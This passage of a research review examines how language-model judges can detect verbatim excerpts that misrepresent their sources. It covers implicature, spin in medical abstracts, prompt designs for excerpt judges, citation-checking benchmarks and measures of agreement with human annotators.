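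Share of text is the simplest candidate, but it can rate a fair excerpt as more distorted than a misleading one. Suppose that the invented trial report has 5,000 words, of which 250 discuss the patients under 50. An excerpt containing only those words raises the subgroup's share of the text from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20. The report may need only 50 words, or 1% of its length, to state its main result, that 120 patients died in each group. An excerpt of that passage is fair, yet it raises the share of its subject by a factor of 100, five times as much as the misleading excerpt does. Authors often put their most important finding in a single sentence and give pages to details, and a qualifier such as "exploratory" takes up almost no space.

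Sentiment difference, which ExtEval uses, fails for another reason. A ten-sentence film review might praise the acting and photography in the first nine sentences, then say in the last that the ending ruins the film and nobody should see it. If a sentiment model gives each sentence of praise 0.9 and the last sentence 0.1, the average for the review is 0.82. Quoting one of the first nine sentences on a poster produces a difference of only 0.08, although it would leave readers thinking that the critic recommends the film. Quoting the last sentence fairly reports the critic's verdict but produces a difference of 0.72.

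The steak summary suggests that comparing sentiment can miss an error completely, because the summary's excited tone is much like the article's and naming the wrong winner need not change that tone. Average sentiment can also hide disagreement. A report that quotes equal numbers of enthusiastic and furious residents may have the same average as a neutral sentence about the time of the meeting. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier study by Jackie Cheung, who found that summaries built from extracted sentences failed to convey how controversial their sources were.

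The importance of a passage, like the fairness of an excerpt, depends on the claim. These measures compare only the excerpt and the source, so they can't take the claim into account. Combining them or adding similar ones, such as whether a passage appears in the title or the conclusion, would not change this.

### Testing the implied claim

A good defense of the entailment test is that the checker tested the wrong sentence and should have tested the claim a reader takes from the excerpt. "The treatment saves lives" would then fail because the trial report does not entail it, and "the wrestlers won" would fail because the steak article contradicts it. Developers could keep their existing inference models and change only the input.

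This works if the claim is written out beside the excerpt, as in a legal brief or a cited answer. When it isn't, somebody has to work out what the excerpt implies before the test can begin, and the verdict depends on the wording they choose. The subgroup sentence could lead to at least three different claims:

| Claim taken from the excerpt | Does the whole report entail it? |
|---|---|
| Fewer patients under 50 died in the treatment group | Yes |
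| The treatment prevented deaths among patients under 50 | No, because chance could explain the difference |
| The treatment saves lives | No, and the main result counts against it |

A checker that chooses the first claim will pass the excerpt, because that claim only restates it. To choose the second or third, the checker must account for how people read, which is already a large part of judging whether the excerpt is fair.

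Entailment is also too strict for many inferred claims. Suppose a large, well-run trial finds a clear fall in deaths, and a newspaper quotes the main result. Readers will infer that the treatment would help similar patients in future. The trial report strongly supports this but does not entail it, since the next thousand patients could respond differently. A strict entailment test would therefore flag a fair excerpt. The comparison between two readers avoids this problem because someone who reads the whole report will draw the same conclusion.

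### Grice's account of implied meaning

Philosophers call a meaning that goes beyond the literal words in this way an implicature. Paul Grice gave the classic account in a 1975 essay, "Logic and Conversation". He argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he sorted these expectations into four groups of maxims. Under quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Under quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under relation, they should be relevant, and under manner, they should be clear and orderly. A listener assumes the speaker is following these maxims and works out what the speaker must mean if that is so.

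Suppose someone asks whether the treatment in the invented trial saves lives, and receives only the subgroup sentence. The listener then makes three assumptions that the whole report does not support. The listener takes the lower number of deaths to be an effect of the treatment, because a reply should be relevant. They assume the difference is unlikely to be chance, because a speaker should have evidence. And they assume that no more important result points the other way, because a speaker should give enough information.

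A trial statistician could use the maxim of Quantity to reach a different conclusion. A speaker with good results for all 1,000 patients would surely have reported them, so the mention of a small subgroup suggests that the overall result was disappointing.

Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting the original words. For example, a speaker can say "Among patients under 50, deaths were 40% lower, but that was probably chance." Ending the sentence with "but they were not lower" would be a contradiction, because the first part entails that deaths were lower. The trial report cancels the implicature of its subgroup sentence by giving the main result and calling the analysis exploratory, but someone who copies the sentence alone leaves the cancellation out.

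### How well models recognise implicature

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, tested whether models recognise implicatures and their cancellation. They defined both with probabilities. Let b be a belief, c the context, u a remark and v a later remark, and let G be the probability that the people in the conversation share the belief. The first remark implies b if

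G(b | c, u) > G(not b | c, u),

and the second cancels the implicature if

G(b | c, u, v) < G(b | c, u).

For an excerpt, u would be the copied words and v a qualifying passage. The first condition is met when the belief is more likely than not. The second is much weaker than the earlier conditions for an unfair excerpt, because any fall in probability meets it, even from 90% to 89%. A model can therefore score well on it while barely changing its estimate.

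The test has 271 items. Some come from news text. For example, a passage about research on Fuji apples says that growers have developed strains that age as well as Granny apples, which suggests that Fuji apples last as long. A further sentence says that flaws in the experiments cast doubt on that suggestion. Other items use "some" to suggest "not all", or come from short invented exchanges and recorded telephone conversations.

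The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising implicatures in the news items and the items with "some". On the 50 items from natural conversations, models struggled to do better than guessing. They also had more trouble than people with cancellation, especially in natural settings. Qwen 3 32B Thinking was less accurate than people even when the second remark explicitly denied the belief.

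In a control experiment, models often chose the right belief without seeing the context or the remark. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues therefore suspect that models sometimes succeeded because the right belief was plausible even without that information. An excerpt judge that worked like this would handle ordinary implications well and surprising ones badly. The items are only a few sentences long, so they don't test whether a model can find a qualification many pages away.

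Context can change a sentence's implicature even when the words stay the same, such as when someone moves it from a report to an advertisement. Arai and Ren (2026) tested this effect in *DRInQ* by keeping a question the same and varying the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a father says it to a daughter playing a game, but an admission when a panicked student asks her classmates. Models chose among five possible meanings.

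On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65% and GPT-5 with 62%. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between people and models in everyday use. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because people and models had disagreed about them, and kept only those on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which favours a high human score. The models frequently chose a meaning stronger than the context supported. When an older sibling offered to carry a younger one's heavy shopping, people took it as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." An excerpt judge with the same tendency would read exaggerated claims into fair excerpts and then flag those excerpts.

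Results depend heavily on the task. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models with people on prompts its researchers wrote, and found that GPT-4's interpretations of emotional remarks followed the human pattern very closely. The smaller models did less well overall. The researchers warned against treating the close match as proof of human-like competence.

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, obtained more encouraging results on material closer to misleading excerpts. The study covers 2,216 fact-checked public messages, many from politicians. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to state what a typical reader would conclude from each message. Depending on the model, 84% to 97% of answers fully matched the reference interpretation in meaning, and at most 2% clearly differed.

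However, each message came with a short description of its context, which an excerpt doesn't provide and which could nearly give away the answer. For a governor's post about record credit card debt, the models were told that he was criticising President Biden's economic policies and linking the debt to them. A model also drafted the labels, which human annotators then checked and revised, so the final labels may resemble model answers more than labels written independently by people would.

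The same models were much worse at identifying how a message misled. They chose among six mechanisms, such as omission and exaggeration, and a seventh option for messages that did not mislead. Claude Fable 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 0.52 across the options. On the "not misleading" option it scored 0.39, and none of the other four models scored above 0.18. Only 63 messages in the collection were not misleading, so these scores are weak evidence that models would flag many fair messages as misleading. The models also lacked the fact-check articles, and without them it is hard to tell what a message has left out. A long-context judge with the whole source would find omissions easier to detect.

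Yi also describes MM-Misleading, a 2026 dataset from Li and colleagues for comparing what a news preview suggests with what the full article supports. This is very close to comparing a reader of an excerpt with a reader of its source, although the previews also include images.

Checking the implied claim requires both suggesting what a reader might infer and deciding which inferences are likely. In one study from Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke's *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), a language model proposed interpretations of a remark, and further model calls judged whether Grice's maxims could explain why the speaker had chosen those words. The proposed interpretations were generally suitable. The judging steps were less reliable, and did better with intuitive questions than with theoretical ones. A model may therefore be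 better at listing plausible readings than at deciding which one an ordinary reader would choose.

### Spin in medical abstracts

A model that recognises a text as slanted can still be influenced by it. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, studied this with spin, reporting that overstates a treatment's benefits. They used 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had found no statistically significant benefit on its main outcomes. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract, kept it within 25 words of the original length and replaced the drug names with labels such as "treatment A".

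One pair closely resembles the invented trial. It describes a trial of whether an extra procedure helped doctors find precancerous changes in the cervix. The version with spin highlighted a higher detection rate among women with mildly abnormal test results, 14.4% against 11.4%, and concluded that the procedure was clinically useful for them. The neutral version gave the result for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

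Yun and colleagues asked 22 models whether each abstract contained spin. The models' average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. The models then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, and their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the versions with spin than for the neutral ones. The earlier study had given the two kinds of abstract to separate groups of clinicians and cancer researchers, whose average ratings differed by only 0.71 points.

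Every model, including those that were good at detecting spin, was more susceptible to it than the human experts were. A model could therefore identify an abstract as slanted when asked directly and still overrate the treatment when asked something else. The effect also appeared in plain-language summaries that the models wrote, although only other models rated those summaries.

Some of the difference between versions may be reasonable. The neutral versions used cooler language, and some also included results that the originals left out. Readers who aren't told about a disappointing result have less reason for doubt. But the difference between the two groups of human experts was far smaller. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

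Changing the prompt reduced the effect. When Yun and colleagues told the models whether each abstract contained spin, the average difference fell from 3.38 points to 1.94. Giving each model its own earlier verdict reduced it to 2.59. Asking a model to look for spin and then rate the benefit in the same prompt reduced it most, to 1.14, which was still above the experts' 0.71.

The gains were less consistent on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o had written the neutral versions of these abstracts, and average detection accuracy was only 60%. The correct labels reduced the difference in perceived benefit from 1.99 points to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00. Asking for detection first helped again, though less than it had with the cancer trials.

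## How a long-context model is asked to judge an excerpt

Yun and colleagues changed models' ratings a good deal in an experiment with cancer abstracts by changing only the prompt. Anyone who builds an excerpt judge therefore has to choose carefully the text it receives, the order of that text, the question it answers, the rating scale, and which passages it must cite. Nobody seems to have compared these choices on verbatim excerpts that people had labelled fair or unfair, and most of the evidence comes from citation checking.

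### What the judge sees

If the claim isn't written out, the judge needs the text around the quotation to infer it. For example, the subgroup sentence from the invented trial supports one claim in an advertisement for the treatment and a different one in an article about how small subgroups mislead.

Surrounding text can make a small model a worse judge. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a test in which models checked claims against up to 6,000 characters of a web page. When the models were also given the original question and the full answer containing the claim, the scores of four Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters fell from 0.57–0.67 to 0.34–0.42. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 stayed close to 0.7.

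Deciding how much of the source to show is harder. According to *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025), sentences taken from a paper lose their context and filtering may remove crucial evidence, but a full paper is hard to check in a single pass.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, compared several ways of adding a cited paper's full text. They used 222 citations from NealSmith, a collection covering influential journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The model, Qwen-Plus, had to decide whether the cited paper supported the citing sentence, contradicted it or did not settle the matter. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the three labels and for "contradict" alone.

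| Text from the cited paper | Average F1 | F1 for "contradict" |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 35.9 | 15.6 |
| Abstract and the ten sentences most similar to it | 38.1 | 19.3 |
| Abstract and the ten sentences most similar to the citation | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| Whole text | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Passages that match the citation in wording or meaning | 41.8 | 16.7 |
| Six passages from a search for support and refutation | 43.3 | 24.3 |

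All of these scores are low. About three quarters of the citations in the original collection were accurate, so a checker that answered "support" every time would average about 29. SciBERT, a small model that Huang and colleagues trained on the task, reached 53.2 when given the abstract and ten sentences. The labels may explain part of the difficulty, because Huang and colleagues counted a citation as contradicted even if the paper partly substantiated it, and a model might reasonably call such a citation supported. Unfair excerpts would cause the same problem, because their sources rarely contradict them outright.

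Giving the model the whole text worked slightly worse than giving it the abstract alone. The test used one model and 222 citations, so the difference could be chance, but it is no evidence that more text helps by itself. The best prompted result came from a targeted search. A model wrote two imaginary pieces of evidence, one supporting the citation and one refuting it. The system then searched the paper using the citation and both pieces, and passed six passages to Qwen-Plus. On a second dataset, SciFact, this search scored 65.4, against 70.9 for the abstract with ten added sentences. SciFact's annotators had worked from abstracts, so text from elsewhere in the paper could hardly help.

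Similarity is a poor guide for finding passages that qualify a claim. The invented trial report might include the sentence "Analyses by age were exploratory." It shares no important words with "Among patients under 50, deaths were 40% lower in the treatment group", so a search based on similar wording could easily miss it.

Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, measured how much accuracy drops when software has to find the passages itself. Their tool, RefVerifier, checks citations in scientific manuscripts. They took 100 citations from Citation-Integrity, a dataset of biomedical papers, and gave models either the dataset's evidence passages or the top three passages the tool retrieved. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, at medium reasoning effort, was right on 73% of citations with the dataset's passages and 64% with the retrieved ones. The open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra dropped from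 64% to 47%. Across seven configurations, accuracy dropped by 5 to 17 points.

In a separate test of the retrieval step, the best configuration found at least one annotated passage for 69% of citations, but on average it found only about half of the annotated passages, so it could miss one that qualifies the claim. By default, RefVerifier now sends the complete paper to a large model, which finds the evidence and gives a verdict in one call. This mode found annotated evidence about as often (68%), but the comparison of supplied and retrieved passages did not include it.

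*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a judge the whole cited paper with giving it selected passages. Its system ranks the paper's paragraphs by their similarity to the citing sentence and keeps three. It consults a large model only if a small inference model can't settle the case. On a benchmark of 6,350 false citations, which a model wrote and experts checked, GPT-5 scored 92.1% with the whole paper in one prompt and 98.8% inside the staged system. An item counted as correct if any of three attempts gave the right verdict and the right explanation. Because every citation was false, the benchmark doesn't measure how many good citations either method would flag.

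The staged system would also work badly for excerpts. It accepts a citation when the small model gives more than 90% probability that some three-sentence window entails it, unless another window contradicts it just as clearly. A verbatim excerpt will almost always pass this entailment test, so the large model will almost never receive it.

A small experiment favours giving the model the full document. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) reports how well a model found 11 flaws that researchers had planted in policy studies. The model found 8 when working from retrieved passages and all 11 when given the full document for each narrow question. The three it missed were omissions, which retrieval is weak at finding because there is no passage to retrieve.

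To approve an excerpt, a judge must establish that the source contains no serious qualification, which it can't do from a selection of passages. At least one step should therefore receive the whole source, even if the final step works from a few passages. The judge still might not use all of the source, because models make mistakes on long inputs.

### The order of the prompt

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) puts the source first, then the summary under review, then the questions. A prompt for judging excerpts could follow the same order, with the excerpt and the claim after the source. Putting the claim first might influence how the model reads everything after it, though it would also tell the model what to look for.

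The order of the evidence can affect a verdict too. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset built from the work of fact-checking organisations. Each claim came with a prepared packet of passages. A nine-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims when it read each packet once, and on 196 when the researchers ran it five times with the passages in different orders and took the majority verdict. The repetition may have helped as much as the shuffling. Shuffling the paragraphs of a report could destroy its meaning, but a developer can still run an excerpt judge several times.

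### Asking directly

The simplest procedure needs one prompt. For the invented trial, it might read:

> Here is a trial report, followed by a sentence quoted from it. Someone has used the sentence to support the claim that the treatment saves lives. Does the sentence fairly represent what the whole report says about this claim? Answer "fair" or "unfair" and give your reason.

A good judge will answer "unfair", because 120 patients died in each group. But the prompt doesn't define "fairly", so the model may check only that the sentence is true and appears in the report, and then approve it. Defining fair representation in the prompt should reduce this risk. A definition won't help if the model reads the subgroup paragraph closely and overlooks the main result, and someone who sees only the verdict "fair" can't tell that this happened.

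### Comparing two readers

Another procedure turns the definition itself into prompts, with one call for each of the two readers. The first call contains only the excerpt:

> A patient with no training in statistics reads this sentence from a trial report: "Among patients under 50, deaths were 40% lower in the treatment group." How likely would the patient then think it is that the treatment saves lives? Answer from 0% to 100%.

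A separate call gives the model the whole report instead of the sentence, with the same question. Software compares the two answers with a threshold the developer chose beforehand. If the model answers 75% for the excerpt and 8% for the report, the excerpt meets even Ought's strict condition. The calls have to be separate because a model that has just read the report can't easily answer for someone who hasn't.

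*The Facade of Truth* (2026), a study of deceptive evidence, contains a similar prompt, which also concerns other people's beliefs and not the model's own. The model must explain the role of some evidence in "changing public belief about the claim", and issue a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true.

The comparison fails if the model can't reason as the patient would. A model that reasons like a trial statistician might distrust any subgroup result and answer 20% for the excerpt. The fall to 8% for the full report would then seem small enough for the excerpt to pass. A model may also recognise a real drug from its training data and give the same answer both times. If it overlooks the main result in the full report, both answers will be high. A slanted report could have the same effect, since the models in the spin experiment overrated treatments even when they could identify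 the slant.

False alarms are also possible, because two answers from a model can differ by chance. The developer can average several runs of each call, and should measure how much the answers usually differ for fair excerpts. Even a correct alarm gives a reviewer only two numbers and no passage to look up.

### Searching for a qualifying passage

A third procedure starts by looking for the text that would do the most damage:

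> Here is a trial report and a sentence quoted from it to support the claim that the treatment saves lives. Copy the passage from elsewhere in the report that would most change the mind of someone who had read only the quoted sentence. If there is none, answer "none".

In a new call, the model then receives the excerpt and the passage and judges whether a patient who had read both would still draw the conclusion the excerpt suggests. For the trial, the search should return the sentence reporting 120 deaths in each group. For the narrower claim that the treatment lowers deaths in patients under 50, the best passage would be the one describing the analysis as exploratory. The prompt refers to what would "change the mind" of a reader, rather than what would weaken the claim, so that it also covers an excerpt that makes a strong result look doubtful.

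This procedure can miss evidence spread across the source, like the four details in the earlier film-review example. A judge that sees only the strongest detail might let the excerpt pass. Asking for every relevant passage would help, but not when the source shows a problem that no passage states, as in Ought's example of the reviewer excited about a film's artistic treatment of history.

The search can also cause false alarms, since most reports contain some caveat. Suppose a report with a strong main result mentions that twelve patients left the trial early, and adds ten pages later that the result would be the same if all twelve had died. The search may return only the first statement. If the final call also included the whole report, the judge could find the second, but the call would cost more.

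Pavlíček and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, which they call a Tribunal. One model call proposes quotations for or against the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Software checks that the quotations are genuine. A further call decides what each quotation establishes, without being shown the first call's interpretation of it. Fixed rules then determine the verdict, if any.

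Used alone, the Tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 of the 300 claims, depending on the models in each role, and it reached no verdict on almost half of them. Using its verdict where it reached one, and the nine-billion-parameter model's own verdict elsewhere, gave 195 correct verdicts. The majority of five readings, which took a similar amount of computation, gave 196, so the organised search for counter-evidence did no better than repeated reading. However, the packets already contained the relevant evidence, so the test didn't measure the benefit of searching a long document for something that a single reading would overlook.

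### Splitting the question

Developers can also replace a broad question with several narrow ones. Sheth and colleagues had a model generate 30 questions for checking summaries and sorted them into five groups of six, covering topics such as factual accuracy and certainty calibration. The questions in the table adapt three of them to excerpts.

| Problem | Question for the judge | Answer for the trial |
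|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Does the excerpt leave out a condition, limitation or exception that changes how a reader should interpret it? | Yes, the report calls the analysis exploratory |
| Exaggerated certainty | Does the claim present as certain something that the source presents as tentative? | Yes, "saves lives" treats a difference that may be chance as an effect |
| Changed scope | Does the claim cover more people or situations than the evidence does? | Yes, it covers patients of all ages |

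A copied sentence keeps whatever certainty and scope it had in the source, so the judge needs the claim to answer the last two questions. Li and colleagues define a similar question about scope, and another that covers both selective quotation and omitted qualifiers. Their classifier stops at the first error it finds, which is enough to reject a citation but gives an editor an incomplete list of what to fix.

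Narrow questions can miss a problem that nobody anticipated. For example, the summary of the steak-eating contest left out the winner, and questions about dropped conditions, exaggerated certainty or changes of scope would not cover that omission. One of the 30 questions, about whether a summary reflects the relative importance of the source's key points, comes closer to covering it. A broad question at the end of the list would let the judge report any other problem.

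Sheth and colleagues tested whether the questions improved verdicts on the faithfulness of machine-written answers and news summaries. The model scored each question from 0 to 10, and a small neural network, trained on labelled English examples, turned the groups' average scores into a verdict. With Qwen-235B, balanced accuracy rose from 76.7% under a direct prompt to 81.6% on answers in four other languages, and from 70.1% to 74.9% on summaries in eight. OpenAI's larger open model, OSS-120B, gained only about 0.3 points on each.

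Most of Qwen's improvement on the answers depended on the trained network. When Qwen combined the scores itself, its accuracy was 77.2%, barely higher than with the direct prompt. On the summaries it kept most of the gain, at 74.3%. A developer with no labelled excerpts for training the network could therefore get much less from the same questions.

With the same method of writing questions, scoring each group in a separate call instead of all at once also raised accuracy, from 79.1% to 81.0% on the answers and from 77.4% to 78.6% on the summaries.

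Averaging scores is risky for excerpts, because one omission can make an excerpt unfair. If a judge gives 0 for a dropped condition and 10 for the other five questions in the group, the average is still 8.3. Using the lowest score would keep the omission visible, but a single mistaken answer could then cause a false alarm. The scale can also be misread, because in the prompt for summaries 10 always means completely faithful, while many of the questions ask whether an error is present. A model that takes 10 to mean "yes" will reverse the result for those questions.

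### The answer scale

Answers of "fair" or "unfair" are easy to count, but they don't distinguish a mild overstatement from a reversal of the source's conclusion. A middle label solves this only if everyone agrees on how to use it. One of RefVerifier's four labels, "partially supported", covers overstatements, missing nuances and shifts of scope. The test data had no such label, so Mocan and colleagues scored it in two ways. On Citation-Integrity, gpt-5.6-terra's accuracy was 72% when they counted "partially supported" as supported, and 32% when they counted it as not enough information.

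The comparison between supplied and retrieved passages used the more lenient count. A model that detected a missing nuance therefore scored the same as one that detected nothing, although an excerpt judge's whole task is to tell these cases apart. In a separate test on eight manuscripts, RefVerifier agreed with a human annotator on 71% of verdicts. In most of the disagreements, the annotator rated the citation as supported and the tool rated it as only partially supported.

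Judges also underuse labels for mixed evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 AVeriTeC claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail, demonstrated it three times and told the models not to choose a side when it applied. The models still answered "supports" or "refutes" for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models read both parts and answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

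Xu then asked the models, in a fresh context, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two models gave usable results, and each recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the conflicting cases where it had earlier chosen a side. They reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the cases where choosing a side had been correct. An excerpt judge could answer a separate question about qualifying passages before giving a verdict. Xu did not have new human annotators check the dataset's labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of the evidence.

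### The passages the judge must cite

If the judge must copy the source passage behind its verdict, software can catch invented evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* describes a check that accepts exact matches, small differences in formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. The check for an excerpt judge should be stricter about ellipses, because the omitted words could be the ones that answer an apparent caveat.

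A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim it is attached to. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its clinical claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. A further search of the sections the model had read found better quotations and raised the figure to 85.1%, so much of the missing support was available but not quoted. A judge might likewise call an excerpt unfair for a good reason and then cite a passage that doesn't show why.

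A verdict of "fair" is harder to document, because no passage can prove that the source contains no qualification. But the judge can quote the most serious qualification it found and explain why it wouldn't change the reader's mind. If the judge quotes a minor caveat from the appendix, a reviewer who knows that the source's main result conflicts with the excerpt can tell that the judge missed that result.

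## How well model judges agree with people

To test these procedures, researchers have to compare a model's verdicts with verdicts they trust, which usually come from people. People disagree about what is misleading, so how closely a model can be expected to match them depends partly on how closely they match each other.

### Agreement between annotators

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,600 summaries of copied text. Both annotators called 79 of them misleading, and another 70 were called misleading by only one annotator, so the two agreed on 1,530 summaries (95.6%).

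Most of this agreement was unavoidable because the label is rare. Two people who each called 5% of the summaries misleading at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues don't say how the 70 disputed labels were divided between the two annotators. If they split evenly, each annotator called 79 + 35 = 114 summaries misleading, or 7.1%, and

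chance agreement = 0.071² + 0.929² ≈ 0.868

kappa = (0.956 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.67.

If one annotator had applied all 70 disputed labels, kappa would still be 0.67. When one annotator called a summary misleading, the other agreed 69% of the time.

The annotators probably agreed less than this at first. After labelling independently, each annotator reviewed the summaries that they had passed but their partner had called misleading, and could see the partner's answers. They didn't have to change their labels, but any change turned a disagreement into an agreement. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed. If 26 of the 79 shared labels came from this review, kappa before it would have been 0.49.

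People agree somewhat better on whether a source supports a statement. In *FACTUM* (2026), a study of faulty citations in machine-written answers, two assessors checked 100 such judgements and reached an average kappa of 0.71. The model judge, Llama-3.1-70B, reached 0.68 against the human labels, so on this narrow question it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

A high kappa between a model and the final human labels can hide a lot of disagreement among the people who produced them. For *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), two coders labelled the stance of 153 news items about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, such as whether an item assigned blame or offered reassurance. They disagreed on 67 items, with a kappa of 0.48. A third analyst then settled every disagreement by applying the written coding rules. The language model's kappa against the settled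 labels was 0.89. A model can closely match one person's consistent use of a rule even when two other people often apply the same rule differently.

### Alarms when misleading text is rare

Suppose a judge flags 90% of misleading summaries and passes 90% of the others. Researchers call the first figure sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and the second specificity. Among the 1,600 summaries, this judge would flag about 71 of the 79 misleading ones, along with 152 of the other 1,521. Only 71 of its 223 alarms would be right, or 32%. In general,

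precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of all items that are misleading, here 4.9%. For 90% of its alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.5%, which allows only eight false alarms in the whole collection.

The rarity of misleading summaries lowers kappa as well as precision. The original judge's kappa would be 0.80 on a test set with equal numbers of misleading and fair items, but only 0.43 on the summaries. A kappa from a balanced benchmark therefore can't be compared directly with the annotators' 0.67. A judge that is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of summary would agree with the final labels much less closely than the two annotators agreed with each other.

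### Tests of support

When researchers plant errors themselves, they know what they changed, so they don't need people to judge every item. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) applied this approach to legal citations by planting errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in US appeals courts before 2022. They also added 300 statements of what a case had decided, which language models had written in an earlier study, and checked each one by hand. Only 42 were correct, so this part of the benchmark contains many errors that nobody planted.

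Two of the five error types are relevant to excerpts. Liu and colleagues created misquotations by replacing one or two quoted words with synonyms, and misrepresentations by changing what a brief claimed a case had decided. For example, they changed a statement that certain rules could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge into a statement about "any private policies" under Kansas law.

GPT-5 with search tools found the most errors, 84.4% overall, including 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresentations, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error recorded in the benchmark. Claude Code, a programming assistant running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. A smaller share of either system's flags would probably be correct on real filings, where errors are likely to be rarer.

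Some of these mistakes came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database the models could search, rather than from misreading. The test set included 132 correct citations that were missing from the database, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them. An excerpt judge that already has the source would not face this problem. But the benchmark tests only whether a case supports a claim, not whether an excerpt represents the case fairly. If a lawyer accurately quotes a rule from a ruling but leaves out the exception that follows, none of the five error types clearly covers the omission.

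In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice errors planted in the work of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. An editing model inserted one flaw into a report or into the record of the agent's steps and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the flaw was present in the altered version and absent from the original, with a kappa of 0.86. They knew which flaw to look for, so that figure doesn't show how often a person would notice it unprompted.

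Each judge then scored the two versions separately and was correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. On 200 pairs of reports, GPT-5.3-Codex did best with 47.5% correct, while GPT-5.4 reached 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 35.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.5%. Ties counted as misses, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss. A judge that gave both versions the same score in 40% of pairs and guessed in the rest would average 30%. The low accuracy does show that a planted flaw often failed to lower the judge's score.

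The judges did better when they scored reports in sections, with GPT-5.4 rising to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 56.9%. Scoring in sections helped them detect local flaws, including omitted evidence, but they detected drift off topic more easily when they read the whole report. The flaws cover several aspects of quality, including whether the report is faithful to its evidence, but none tests whether a verbatim excerpt represents its source. Since every pair contains a flawed version, the results don't measure how often a judge would object to a sound report.

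### Tests of completeness

Judging completeness means deciding whether a text includes the essential information, which is closer to the problem with excerpts. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this in ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of answers. The judge receives some source text and two answers based on it, and chooses the better one. Xu and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a judge as correct only if it was right both times, so random choices would succeed 25% of the time.

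OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, had the following results on support and completeness.

| How the worse answer differs | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| It contains unsupported statements | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| It leaves out essential information | 48.4% | 63.7% |

On answers to questions, o1 did much worse at judging omissions than unsupported statements. On summaries it did slightly better on omissions, so the difficulty depends on how the benchmark was built. The summary pairs came from existing human ratings of natural errors. In some of the question pairs, a model had created the worse answer by removing the material behind certain citations and expanding on what remained, so that answer was still accurate and about as long as the better one. Selective quotation also gives some true material more weight by leaving other material out, although these answers were paraphrases.

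Many correct choices may have rested on poor reasons. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to read the explanations of six judges and decide whether each correct choice was based on the right criterion. When only choices that met this test were counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average, with most of the problems in completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o isn't a reliable checker, since it scored only 39.6% when judging the completeness of answers itself. Still, anyone testing an excerpt judge should check that the passage it cites would change a reader's view.

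*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests whether models can detect omissions in Korean legal texts, such as summaries of court decisions. The researchers removed facts, precedents or legal provisions essential to a correct account. Three attorneys reviewed every item, and the researchers dropped any item on which the attorneys could not agree. Models then accepted or rejected each text, and the researchers averaged the F1 scores for the two answers.

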